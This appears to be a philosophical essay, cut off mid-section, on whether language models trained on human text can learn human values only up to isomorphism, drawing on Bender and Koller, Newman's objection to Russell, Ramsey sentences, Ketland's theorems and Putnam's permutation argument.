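# Can training on human text recover human values only up to isomorphism?

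## The question and the concepts it rests on

Large language models learn to predict text, most of which records what people did, asked for, praised and regretted. Many AI safety researchers hope to use this record for value learning, in which a system infers what people value from data instead of being given a written list. The philosophical doubt is that text shows how words relate to other words, but not the things the words are about. A system might therefore learn the whole pattern of human values, every relation of better and worse, without learning which things those relations hold between. In mathematical terms, it would have recovered the values "only up to isomorphism". Philosophers of science have debated a claim of the same form about physics since the 1920s.

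Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has a thought experiment that puts a person in a language model's position. Observational Epidemiology's *Trip to the library* (2025) reproduces much of it. A visitor who knows no Thai sits in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and regular meals. She has nobody to talk to, and Bender has removed every book that contains a picture or a word in another script. Could the visitor learn to understand written Thai? People who hear the puzzle suggest counting the most common strings and assuming they are words like "the" and "to". Bender replies that the visitor would be relying on what she already knows about languages, and that function words would tell her little about content anyway. Finding a translation of a book she knows would also bring in outside knowledge. Comparing the strings on different shelves would sort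 the vocabulary by topic without revealing what the topics are. The visitor might eventually write Thai that a Thai speaker could understand, but on Bender's view she would still have no access to the content of the books.

The visitor also reads about the things Thai writers care for, in sermons, divorce cases and letters home. After some decades she can fill the gap in a sentence about a man who left his child, choosing the word that a Thai speaker would recognise as "cruel". She knows that this word and another (meaning "kind") appear in opposite contexts, and she knows hundreds of words that go with each. It is much less clear whether she knows that the writers prefer kindness.

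The visitor has one advantage over a machine because she has lived among people. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad imagines someone who must learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more signs the learner doesn't understand. He calls this difficult for someone learning a second language and thinks it impossible for someone learning a first. On his account, codebreakers and people who decipher dead scripts succeed at something similar because they can guess from a language they already know and their experience of the world.

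The pattern may need very little outside help. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* gives the example of a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. Alone it is close to useless, but adding one short text in both Linear A and English, enough to translate the language, would make the whole encyclopaedia readable. A random string of the same length would need a key so large that the key itself would have to contain all the facts. A short key is enough for the encyclopaedia because its writers knew the world and left traces of it in the arrangement of their signs. The encyclopaedia lacks reference, the link between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it is about, and a few fixed terms might restore it. A fixed term is a word or relation whose link to the world is settled by something other than its place in the pattern.

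### Structures and symmetries

A relational structure is a set of items together with the relations among them, whatever the items are. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, give an example with three items and one relation, which runs from the first to the second, from the second to the third and from the first to the third. Three people of different heights have this structure, with "taller than" as the relation. So do three books at different prices, or three suitcases of different weights.

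An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves every relation in both directions. For example, we can match three people of different heights with three books of different prices by pairing the tallest person with the most expensive book, the shortest with the cheapest, and the remaining person with the remaining book. One person is then taller than another exactly when the first person's book costs more than the second's, so we can't tell the people from the books by structure alone.

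In logic, a relation's extension is the set of actual things it holds of. Knowing the extension tells us more than knowing only the structure. Frigg and Votsis illustrate extensions with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The creatures with hearts are the same creatures as those with kidneys, so a complete list of them does not settle whether a word means "creature with a heart" or "creature with kidneys". The list does rule out some other meanings, such as "creature with a pharynx", because flatworms called planaria have a pharynx but no heart. The visitor in the library has only the pattern and no such list, while a system that watches people choose between real objects has part of the list.

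An automorphism, or symmetry, is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. It may move items, but it preserves every relation between them. Wigglesworth (2018), in *Non-eliminative Structuralism, Fregean Abstraction, and Non-rigid Structures*, gives the example of two points, each linked to the other. Swapping the points preserves every link. A structure is rigid if its only automorphism leaves every item in place. Ketland (2006), in *Structuralism and the identity of indiscernibles*, cites the natural numbers in their usual order. Zero is the only number with nothing below it, one is the only number with exactly one number below it, and so on, so no number can move. The integers are not rigid, because they run forever in both directions and can all shift up by one without changing their order.

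Whether a structure is rigid depends on which relations one counts as part of it. Wigglesworth's remedy for the two points is to add properties that tell them apart. If one point is red and redness counts as part of the structure, swapping the points no longer preserves the structure. So a vocabulary that looks symmetrical in a sparse description may be rigid in a fuller one.

### Text first, judgments afterwards

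Current models learn in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next piece from the pieces before it. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses the term "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict strings, and its argument is about those systems. Many current models also train on images, so they fall outside that definition.

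Developers then train the model further on people's judgments. In one common method, raters read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second program learns to predict their marks and scores each answer, and the developers adjust the model to produce higher-scoring answers. The second program serves as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to states or actions and stands for what an agent values.

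In pretraining, the word "better" is just another string. A rater's mark moves the model towards one answer and away from the other, and the direction of that movement does not depend on how the model or anyone else interprets "better". The mark is therefore a plausible fixed term, though it may fix less than one would like. Raters usually judge pieces of writing, so the mark is tied to their approval of an answer, and only through that approval to the things the answer is about.

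### Three readings of "only up to isomorphism"

The phrase covers at least three claims, and they differ a good deal in how much they should worry anyone.

On the mildest reading, only the labels or units are arbitrary. A temperature in Fahrenheit is 1.8 times the temperature in Celsius, plus 32, and a physicist can use either scale without losing any fact about heat. Utility scales, which put numbers on how much a person wants things, allow the same freedom. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and is indifferent between a guaranteed cup of tea and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of coffee and a 40 per cent chance of water. If water is set at 0 and coffee at 1, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average, so tea belongs at 0.6.

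John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, some scale *u* represents all of them: the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. They also proved how much freedom remains. Any other scale *v* that represents the same preferences in this way has the form

*v* = *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero.

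One half of this is easy to check, because the average of *au* + *b* over a gamble is *a* times the average of *u*, plus *b*, so a positive *a* doesn't change the order of the gambles. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 20, the utility of water becomes 20, coffee 30 and tea 26, and the gamble averages 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, still equal to tea. This freedom does no harm in a system that serves one person, but it matters in one that adds up several people's utilities, since each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit.

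The condition that *a* be positive matters because a negative *a* reverses every strict preference while preserving every indifference. With *a* = −10 and *b* = 30, water is at 30, coffee at 20 and tea at 24, and the gamble still equals tea, at 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24. A learner who knew only which options the person ranks as equal could not tell this scale from the right one. Knowing which of two options the person strictly prefers would be enough to tell them apart.

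That reversed scale belongs to a more serious reading, on which human values, as text records them, have a nontrivial symmetry, meaning that some items could change places without altering the structure. The most important case is value inversion, which swaps good with bad, and every related term with its opposite, throughout a set of values. Suppose a toy language has only two sentences, "people seek what is good" and "people avoid what is bad". Swapping good with bad and seek with avoid produces the same two sentences in the other order. Real languages are less symmetrical. English has "unhappy" but no "unsad", so if the structure includes how words are built, simply swapping "happy" with "sad" does not preserve it. One such asymmetry is enough to rule out an exact swap, though a learner with limited data might still miss it.

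On the last reading, the whole structure could fit a second subject as well as it fits the first, without any items changing places, as the order of the three heights also fits the three prices. For values, the worry would be that a learner ranks every act correctly, from worst to best, but takes the ranking to be about how often people praise each act in print rather than how good the act is.

A rigid structure rules out exchanging its items, but it can still match a structure about something else. Suppose that a structure S is rigid and that *f* and *g* are both isomorphisms from S to some structure T. Going from S to T by *f* and back by the inverse of *g* gives an automorphism of S. Since S is rigid, this automorphism leaves every item where it was, so *f* and *g* are the same. Once someone has specified T, including which relations on it count, there is therefore exactly one way to match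 S to it. But the argument doesn't determine T. The three heights form a rigid structure, and they match the three prices in exactly one way, just as they match the three weights. Showing that human values form a rigid structure would therefore answer the fear that good and bad have traded places within it, but would not settle what the structure is about.

### Russell, Worrall and knowledge of structure

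Bertrand Russell reached a similar position about the physical world in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). As Frigg and Votsis explain his argument, people are directly acquainted only with their own perceptions, which outside objects cause through a chain of events. Russell assumed that different perceptions have different causes, and that the relations among perceptions mirror the relations among their causes. Perception can therefore reveal the world's structure but not its intrinsic character, and Russell recommended "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties". Max Newman objected the following year that knowing only the world's structure is hardly more than knowing how many things there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes how John Worrall revived the position in 1989 for a different purpose. Successful theories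 of the past were often wrong about what exists, yet their success would be a miracle if they had got nothing right. Worrall gave the example of light, which Augustin Fresnel took for a disturbance in an elastic solid ether and James Clerk Maxwell for one in an electromagnetic field. The continuity between their theories was one of "form or structure, not of content". Worrall concluded that scientists should trust the structure of their theories but withhold belief about the nature of the things that have it.

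Worrall, then, thinks structure is worth having, though the "only" in "only up to isomorphism" makes this easy to forget. Frigg and Votsis also recount a scenario of Quine's that is closer to a language model's situation. A man enters a room that nobody else has seen and reports what is in it. However fully he describes the room, his listeners learn only its structure, because he cannot give them his perceptions. Had they been in the room with him, they could have connected his report to their own perceptions. A model trained only on text has a very large number of such reports, and the parties to the dispute disagree about whether it was ever in the room, or needs to have been.

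Bender and Koller argue that text determines only how words relate to one another, so a system that learns from text alone cannot learn what any word means, including moral words. Some opponents reply that moral words relate to other words in such a distinctive way that these relations are enough to determine their meaning. Others reply that the words in text are still linked to the world because people linked them through long use, and that a model that acquires the words may acquire the link too. Researchers who prefer to learn values from behaviour look to people's choices for what text leaves out, but different reward functions can lead to exactly the same choices.

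## Newman's objection to knowledge of structure alone

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, read his reply to Russell to the Cambridge Moral Science Club in December 1927, and the journal *Mind* published it the following April as *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928). He liked much of the theory and agreed that structure can be worth discovering. His example was the claim that matter consists of atoms. The London Underground "consists of atoms" in his sense, because its passages, halls and tubes fall into stations. One can draw a plan of each station and then a map on which every station is a single dot. Whether matter divides up in a similar way is a question about structure, and physicists had to look for evidence to answer it. Newman objected that if they could know *only* structure, they would have had almost nothing to find out.

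Newman argued that a physicist who knows only the world's structure can report that there is some relation R with respect to which the world has structure W. She can't say what R is, since that would be knowledge of something besides structure. But any collection with enough members has a relation with structure W, so she has learned only that the world has enough members. Russell called the relation "causal continuity", but Newman replied that on Russell's own principles this name could only stand for whatever relation has structure W.

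### Carrying a structure from one set to another

The step about "any collection" is a theorem of set theory, and Ketland gives a short proof in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*. Let M be a structure with a set of items D and a relation R between pairs of them, and let X be any set with at least as many members as D. Then some relation on X gives X, or part of it, the same structure as M.

Because X is large enough, there is a one-to-one map φ that sends each item of D to a different member of X. Use φ to define a relation on X:

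R′ = {(φ(x), φ(y)) : (x, y) is in R}.

Two members of X stand in R′ exactly when the items they came from stand in R. So φ preserves the relation in both directions, which makes it an isomorphism between M and the part of X that φ reaches. The same definition works for each relation if M has several, and for relations among three or more items. The proof assumes nothing about the members of X except that there are enough of them, but it does assume that any set of pairs counts as a relation, as Russell's own definition allowed.

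As a small example, let M be the structure of the three heights, with items 1, 2 and 3 and the relation {(1, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3)}. Let X be three things a person might do with a lost wallet: return it, leave it where it is, or keep the money. If φ sends 1 to returning, 2 to leaving and 3 to keeping, the new relation holds between returning and leaving, leaving and keeping, and returning and keeping. Most people would recognise it as "morally better than". If φ sends 1 to keeping, 2 to leaving and 3 to returning, the new relation is the exact reverse, with keeping the money ranked highest. The 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such maps give six different relations, all with the structure of a ranking. Someone who learns only that *some* relation ranks the three acts has learned nothing specific to those acts, because some relation ranks any three things.

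Rigidity does not help against Newman's objection. A structure with *n* items can be placed on a set of *n* things in *n*! ways (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and two of these ways produce the same relation only if they differ by a symmetry of the structure. The number of different relations is therefore *n*! divided by the number of symmetries. This number is largest for a rigid structure, because its only symmetry is the one that leaves every item in place.

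### Knowing which things the structure is about

Russell had noticed a related difficulty about geometry. Its axioms are true of points in physical space, but they are equally true of lists of numbers, if we treat each list of coordinates as a point. Russell called the physical interpretation the "important" one because, unlike the numerical one, it involves things people perceive. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, stress that solving this problem does not solve Newman's. Even if observation tells us which things a theory is about, many different relations with the same structure will still hold among those things, as the six rankings hold among the same three acts.

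This works only if "knowing which things" is meant in a weak sense. The learner in the wallet case knows that the ranking concerns these three acts, but not which act has which place. If she also knew which act each name in the ranking stood for, she could write out the pairs and rule out five of the six relations. Even then she might think the ranking was about praise, because relations with different meanings can hold between the same things, just as "has a heart" and "has kidneys" mean different things but apply to the same creatures.

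The obvious reply to Newman is that most of the relations his theorem supplies are artificial, like the set of pairs that puts theft at the top, which nobody would mention outside set theory. Newman took this reply seriously and made it precise. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, so that one can specify it only by listing them, and "real" otherwise. Perhaps, then, the physicist should claim that some *real* relation has structure W.

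Newman's answer was to show how to construct a real relation with whatever structure is required. Suppose there are only four events, and we already know one structure they have, so we can name each event after its place in it. Let the names be *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*. Suppose we now want a relation with a different structure, one that links one event to each of the other three and has no other links. We could define it by listing the pairs, *a* with *α*, *a* with *β* and *a* with *γ*, but that relation would be fictitious. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links the same pairs. It is a silly relation, but it is real by Newman's definition because anyone who understands it can work out where it holds without being given a list.

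Demopoulos and Friedman show that this construction works in general. If a real relation on any set of objects has the required structure, we can match those objects one-to-one with the things of interest and call two things related whenever their counterparts are. For example, if someone writes the wallet acts in a column in reversed order, with "keep the money" at the top, the reversed ranking is a real relation between the acts, because each act ranks above those whose descriptions are lower on the page.

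The remaining defence is that such relations are trivial and the physicist means an important one. Newman thought this hopeless for someone who claims to know only structure. She would have to compare the importance of relations while knowing only the pattern in which they hold, which is the same for all of them. Importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman called absurd. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap accepted a very similar idea in the same year. He wanted to define every scientific concept by structure alone, but he saw that shuffling the basic elements would give new relations that satisfied all his definitions. He therefore required the relations to be "founded", meaning roughly that they are natural and people can experience them, and proposed to treat this as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman, and it is hard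 to see how logic alone could tell a natural relation from a shuffled one. Later philosophers have defended similar restrictions on other grounds.

Newman concluded that people's knowledge of the physical world must include at least one relation they know directly, and not just by its structure. His candidate was causal proximity, the relation between events that are next to each other or overlap. Given that relation, "the world has structure W with respect to causal proximity" is a substantial claim that could be false. He also pointed out that once Russell admits one exception, a critic can ask why there should not be others.

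Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928 that his claims about structure had been "either false or trivial", and that he had not really meant them. He had always assumed that perceptions and unperceived events could overlap in space and time, and that people perceive this relation among their own perceptions. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* (Pashby, 2015) argues that Russell's theory therefore already had an answer to the objection, since he held that people perceive some relations. How much the letter concedes is disputed. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) argues that the printed text has lost a crucial "not". Either way, Russell's answer depends on a relation that he knows from his own perceptions and that also holds beyond them. A system that learns values would need something similar, a fixed term that connects its data to what people care about.

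### Ramsey sentences

The modern version of the objection uses a device that the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey described in 1929. Ketland gives a simple case in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*. The physicist Max Born was the grandfather of the singer Olivia Newton-John. Replacing "is the grandfather of" with a variable gives "there is a relation that Max Born bears to Olivia Newton-John". This is true, but it would also be true if they had been strangers, because he was born before her.

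For a whole theory, one first divides the vocabulary in two. Observational terms O₁, …, Oₙ apply to what people can observe, and theoretical terms T₁, …, Tₘ to the rest. If the theory is the single long sentence Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ), its Ramsey sentence is

∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ),

which means that there are some properties and relations t₁, …, tₘ that fit together, and fit the observations, in the way the theory describes. The observational terms stay as they were.

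A toy theory of value shows how much depends on those terms. According to the theory, some acts are good, some are bad, no act is both, and people praise every good act and blame every bad one. Here "praise" and "blame" are observational terms, and "good" and "bad" are theoretical. The theory's Ramsey sentence states that there are two properties, F and G, such that some acts have F, some have G, no act has both, and people praise every act with F and blame every act with G.

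The Ramsey sentence is true if people praise one act and blame another. F can be the property of being that praised act and G the property of being that blamed act, which meets every condition, even if the praised act is flattery and the blamed one an honest report. So the Ramsey sentence adds nothing to what anyone could have learned by listening to people praise and blame. It does constrain F and G a little. F can apply only to acts people praise, so good and bad can't swap places unless praise and blame do too.

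If we also replace "praise" and "blame" with variables, the sentence becomes "There are four properties F, G, P and B such that some act has F, some act has G, no act has both, every act with F has P, and every act with G has B." Any two acts satisfy this, so it means only that there are at least two acts. The original theory was about morality, and the version that kept "praise" and "blame" was about what people say.

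Ketland makes a similar point about physics. Physicists describe the spacetime of special relativity with a mathematical structure whose points are lists of four real numbers. If "this structure represents the world" means only that some relations in the world have the same form, it is equivalent to the claim that the world has at least as many members as there are real numbers.

### The revival of the objection and its repair

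Newman's paper, the only one he published in philosophy, attracted almost no attention for more than fifty years. Demopoulos and Friedman, who revived it in 1985, knew of just one earlier reference to it, in Russell's autobiography. They used its objection against philosophers who hold that a theory's Ramsey sentence expresses all we can know by accepting the theory. They argued that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, the truth of its Ramsey sentence follows by logic and set theory, as long as the world contains the right number of things. They concluded that Ramsey's procedure "trivializes physics", since two theories that agree on everything observable would be equally true, whatever they add about atoms or fields.

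Physicists obviously discover the world's structure rather than stipulate it, so an account on which they could hardly go wrong must leave out something they know. The objection is therefore to the account and does not imply that physics is trivial. The same reasoning can apply to language models. If a system trained on text clearly knows more about human values than how many acts there are, then its knowledge is not purely structural in the sense Newman attacked.

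Demopoulos and Friedman also connect Newman's argument with one that Hilary Putnam later used about reference. Putnam starts with a consistent theory whose observational consequences are all true. He takes an abstract structure that satisfies the theory and has as many items as the world, and matches those items one-to-one with real things, arbitrarily. He then lets each theoretical word refer to the real things matched with its interpretation in the structure. Every sentence of the theory comes out true. So if only observation and structure determined what theoretical words refer to, nothing would make this arbitrary assignment wrong. Putnam uses the same construction as Newman, but his conclusion concerns what words mean as well as what people know.

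The 1985 claim was slightly too strong. Ketland (2013), in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?*, shows why with an example from the logician Johan van Benthem. In the example, the observable things are the natural numbers, and the observational terms are zero and "the next number". The theory contains every truth statable in those terms, plus the claims that zero has a theoretical property F, that the next number after any number with F also has F, and yet that something lacks F.

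This theory is consistent, because any finite part of it is compatible with non-standard "numbers" that can't be reached by counting up from zero, and F can fail for those. Its observational consequences are all true, since it already contains every observational truth and would contradict itself if it implied an observational falsehood. But its Ramsey sentence is false. Among the actual numbers, a property that belongs to zero and always passes to the next number belongs to all of them, so no number can lack it. True observational consequences are therefore not quite enough to make a theory's Ramsey sentence true.

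In 2004 Ketland had already given a corrected version. Logicians call a structure a model of a theory if every sentence of the theory is true in it (the word has nothing to do with language models here). Ketland proved that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that meets two conditions:

- its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the actual world;
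- it has as many unobservable things as the actual world has.

One direction is immediate, because if the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations on the actual world satisfy the theory, and the actual world with those relations is a model of the required kind. For the other direction, we start with a model that meets both conditions. One map takes its observable things to the real ones and preserves every observable relation. Since the model has as many unobservable things as the actual world, there is also a one-to-one map from its unobservable things to the real ones, and any such map will do. We use these maps to carry the theoretical relations over to the actual world, as in the proof of Newman's theorem. With the resulting relations, the actual world satisfies the theory, so the Ramsey sentence is true.

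The correction helps the structural realist very little. Beyond getting the observations right, a Ramsey sentence adds only a claim about how many objects there are. Counterexamples like van Benthem's also need an infinite domain. Ketland's second paper shows that if the domain is finite, and if the observational terms may apply to anything in it, the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when all the theory's observational consequences are true. Limiting the domain to a finite set of acts and words therefore doesn't avoid the objection.

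Newman's objection reduces only the part of a Ramsey sentence that goes beyond observation to a claim about how many objects there are. If the sentence keeps its observational terms, it still includes everything the theory gets right or wrong about observation, which may be a great deal. People often report the objection as if it reduced every Ramsey sentence entirely to a claim about size. John Worrall did so in 2007, and Ketland's blog post *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) corrects him.

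So it matters which terms one keeps. "Part of" can relate two observable things, such as a thumb and a hand. It can also relate an unobservable thing to an observable one, such as a blood cell to a thumb, or two unobservable things, such as a molecule and a blood cell. Ketland's 2004 proof treats these as three separate relations and replaces the last two with variables. Pierre Cruse objected that the mixed relation, between observable and unobservable things, should stay as it is. Ketland replied that this ties unobservable things to observable ones but leaves the relations among unobservable things as open as before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos similarly argued in 2011 that even with the mixed terms kept, the Ramsey sentence is true whenever some relations or other satisfy the theory. Keeping a term constrains only the relations connected to it.

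### Number or pattern

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, argues that two different claims have been called structural knowledge. The first comes from replacing every non-logical term of a theory with a variable, and it amounts to a claim about how many objects there are. The second is knowledge of a particular structure, determined up to isomorphism. Someone who has it knows how the relations between the objects are arranged but not which objects they are, and Lutz calls this "far from trivial". Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, likewise thinks Russell claimed to know an isomorphism class, the family of all structures isomorphic to a given one.

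One of Newman's examples lets us measure the difference. In a group of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no others are acquainted, so acquaintance forms a ring. Each of the six pairs may or may not be acquainted, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance. Someone who hears only that *some* relation among the four forms a ring can rule out none of them, because pairs that form a ring can be picked out whoever knows whom. If she hears that *acquaintance* forms a ring, she knows that each person has exactly one stranger in the group. Only three patterns remain, one for each person who could be A's stranger. If she heard that one definite relation forms a ring, but not that it was acquaintance, she would still learn a lot. She would know that everyone has that relation to exactly two others, and that a message passed along it could reach the whole group.

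The question about human values needs the second kind of knowledge. If "only up to isomorphism" meant the claim about number, one could answer the question without reading any text, since any large enough set of acts carries a relation with the structure of human values. A system trained on random strings would then know as much about ethics as one trained on a library. But people wrote the library, and their preferences affected what they wrote. Whether a learner can recover the structure of those preferences has a definite answer, and it could be no. The answer is definite because the preferences already exist and the learner can be wrong about them, even if it can never identify them.

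The empty version can also return when researchers look inside a trained system. The 2025 paper *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* notes that many structural realists now describe structure with mathematical models instead of Ramsey sentences. It raises a similar worry for them, which is that with enough entities, one can define relations to fit the model. The paper's own proposal, which builds possibility and necessity into structure, is meant to escape the standard objection. A language model contains billions of numbers, so some relation among them is bound to have the structure of human values, but the same is true of the pixels in a large enough collection of photographs. A match is therefore a finding only if the researcher specifies the relation, such as the distance between the internal states that two words produce, and has a reason for choosing it other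 than that it fits.

Knowledge up to isomorphism also leaves open which item has which place in the structure. If a learner knows that "better than" ranks the three wallet acts, but not which act has which place, six rankings are possible. If she learns from outside the pattern that returning the wallet is better than keeping the money, three remain. If she also learns that leaving the wallet lies between the two, only the right one remains. On Bender and Koller's view, she could not learn even the first of these facts from text alone.

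## The case that text fixes only a pattern among words

Bender and Koller argued for this view in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can praise them the way B used to praise A's ideas. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and no earlier message covers the case, so it can't help.

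The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. These intents usually concern the world outside language, and text contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller argue that a learner who has only one side of the relation cannot work out how it matches up with the other.

The story has turned out to be a poor forecast of what language models can do. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a plea for help against a bear and got nonsense back, but current models give sensible advice. Current models are also trained on trillions of words, many of them about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. But better answers do not refute the definition, because Bender and Koller already allowed that the octopus could fool A for a long time without understanding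 her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

### A corpus treated as a theory

With Newman's theorem, the sceptic can make a more exact argument that holds even if the learner never gets an answer wrong. The version below is a reconstruction, since neither Newman nor Ketland applied the theorem to language models, and Bender and Koller reach their conclusion without it. A pseudonymous contributor to *The next page in the book of AI evolution is here*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, did use Newman against the claim that ChatGPT understands words, but did not discuss values.

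The best possible theory of a corpus would describe the strings and their order, the things people write about, and the links between the two, such as the fact that "wallet" refers to wallets. For a system that receives only text, the strings are observable and everything else, including wallets, is unobservable. Reference therefore relates observable things to unobservable ones, which makes it what Ketland calls a "mixed" relation. The system can't observe praise or blame either, because it receives "well done" only as another string.

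1. A learner trained only on text has no data except strings and their arrangement.
2. No arrangement of strings settles what the strings refer to. In the learner's theory, the terms for things, for relations among things and for reference itself therefore work as variables.
3. So the learner knows at most the theory's Ramsey sentence, which states that there are some things, some relations among them and some links from strings to things that fit the strings in the way the theory describes.
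4. By Ketland's theorem, this sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that gets the strings right and contains as many other things as the world does.
5. So apart from its knowledge of text, the learner knows only that there are enough things for the words to stand for.
6. What people value is a fact about acts and outcomes, over and above the strings and the number of things.
7. So the learner does not know what people value.

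Another of Ketland's results explains why fluent answers don't persuade the sceptic. A theory and its Ramsey sentence imply the same sentences in the vocabulary that stays fixed, so a learner who knew only the Ramsey sentence would predict every page about cruelty as well as one who knew what cruelty was.

*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* draws a parallel conclusion about science, that structural realism in its Ramsey form is more or less the same as constructive empiricism. Constructive empiricism is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what people can observe. On the reconstructed argument, a text-trained system could at best be a constructive empiricist about text.

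Steps 3, 5 and 7 are inferences, and step 4 is a theorem. The theorem counts every set of pairs as a relation, so someone who thinks words can mean only natural relations may accept the theorem but reject its use here.

Premise 1 is true of the text-only training that the sceptic has in mind, but false of systems that also learn from images or raters' scores. It also leaves out any biases the learner brings to its data. The message-board thread gives the example of a network that learned the rules of the board game Othello from records of games. Countless other sets of rules fit the same records and differ only on games nobody had played. One contributor suggests that the network found the real rules because they are simpler. That may well be right, but those rival rules predict different games, and it is less clear how a bias towards simplicity would select between interpretations that predict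 exactly the same text.

Premise 6 will seem wrong to anyone who thinks that a moral word's meaning is its place among other words. But the argument depends most on premise 2. Ketland turned the mixed relations into variables "pending further clarification", remarking that he had seen no explicit discussion of the issue. This looks like a technical choice in physics, but applying it to a corpus removes reference, which is what is in dispute, so the sceptic needs a separate reason for it. Causal accounts of reference deny premise 2, since they hold that a word's history can settle what it refers to whether or not the learner could work this out.

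### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam gives a separate reason. Suppose the world contains just two things, the act of returning a lost wallet and the act of keeping it. A small language has five words, including a name for each act, and someone reinterprets all five by swapping the two acts.

| Word | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Return" | returning | keeping |
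| "Keep" | keeping | returning |
| "good" | applies to returning | applies to keeping |
| "bad" | applies to keeping | applies to returning |
| "better than" | holds of returning over keeping | holds of keeping over returning |

"Return is good" is true on the usual interpretation. It is also true on the permuted one, where "Return" names keeping and "good" applies to keeping. "Keep is good" is false on both interpretations, and "Return is better than Keep" is true on both. The words "not", "and" and "some" keep their usual meanings, so longer sentences keep their truth values too. The permutation changes the reference of every word in the table without changing the truth value of any sentence.

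The same thing works in a world of any size. Let π be any one-to-one map from the things in the world onto themselves. If a name used to refer to *a*, let it now refer to π(*a*). If a predicate used to apply to the members of a set F, let it now apply to the set π[F], which contains π(*x*) for each *x* in F. Then

π(*a*) is in π[F] if and only if *a* is in F,

because π never sends two things to the same place. Relations work the same way, pair by pair. "Some" and "all" cause no trouble either, since π reaches everything there is. False sentences stay false, so a learner gains nothing by noticing that the corpus contains lies and mistakes.

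The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives a more everyday example. A four-year-old hears that the sprinters Usain Bolt and Asafa Powell are Jamaican and that Justin Gatlin is not. She thinks "Bolt" is Gatlin's name, "Powell" is Bolt's and "Gatlin" is Powell's. She also thinks "is Jamaican" describes whoever is standing in the outside or middle lane, where Gatlin and Bolt happen to be. Her mistakes cancel out, so she agrees with all three statements. The statements are also true if "Bolt", "Powell" and "Gatlin" name the numbers 3, 5 and 4, and "is Jamaican" means "is odd". Asking her to point at Bolt would immediately reveal her confusion, but nobody could discover it from the sentences she accepts.

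One might reply that people also write about what would happen if things were different, so a match in the actual world is not enough. Putnam designed his best-known example to meet this point. In it, as PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* summarises, "cat" applies to cats*, which may be cherries. His rule for "a cat is on a mat" goes by cases:

- if some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees;
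- if some cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, cats* are cats and mats* are mats;
- otherwise, cats* are cherries and mats* are quarks.

In the first two cases a cat* is on a mat*. In the third case none is, because no cherry is on a quark. The sentence therefore has the right truth value in every possible situation, although in many of them "cat*" refers to cherries.

Putnam leaves the whole text as it is and changes what all the words refer to at once. People new to the argument often object that words have too many connections for anyone to switch them. In *The next page in the book of AI evolution is here*, one contributor points out that exchanging "loves" and "hates" throughout English would wreck it. If Alice hates Bob, other sentences describe her loathing him and perhaps feeding him poison, and all of those would have to change too. That is a good objection to the claim that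 love and hate have symmetrical places in the language, but Putnam's method works just as well on a rigid structure as on a symmetrical one.

### Quine on reference

Quine reached a related conclusion in the 1960s, which he called the inscrutability of reference. A linguist working on an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the life of a rabbit. These phrases apply to different things, since a rabbit's ear is not a rabbit, whereas "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which local expression means "is the same as". If she translates that expression as "belongs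 to the same rabbit as", the rabbit-part interpretation still fits the answers.

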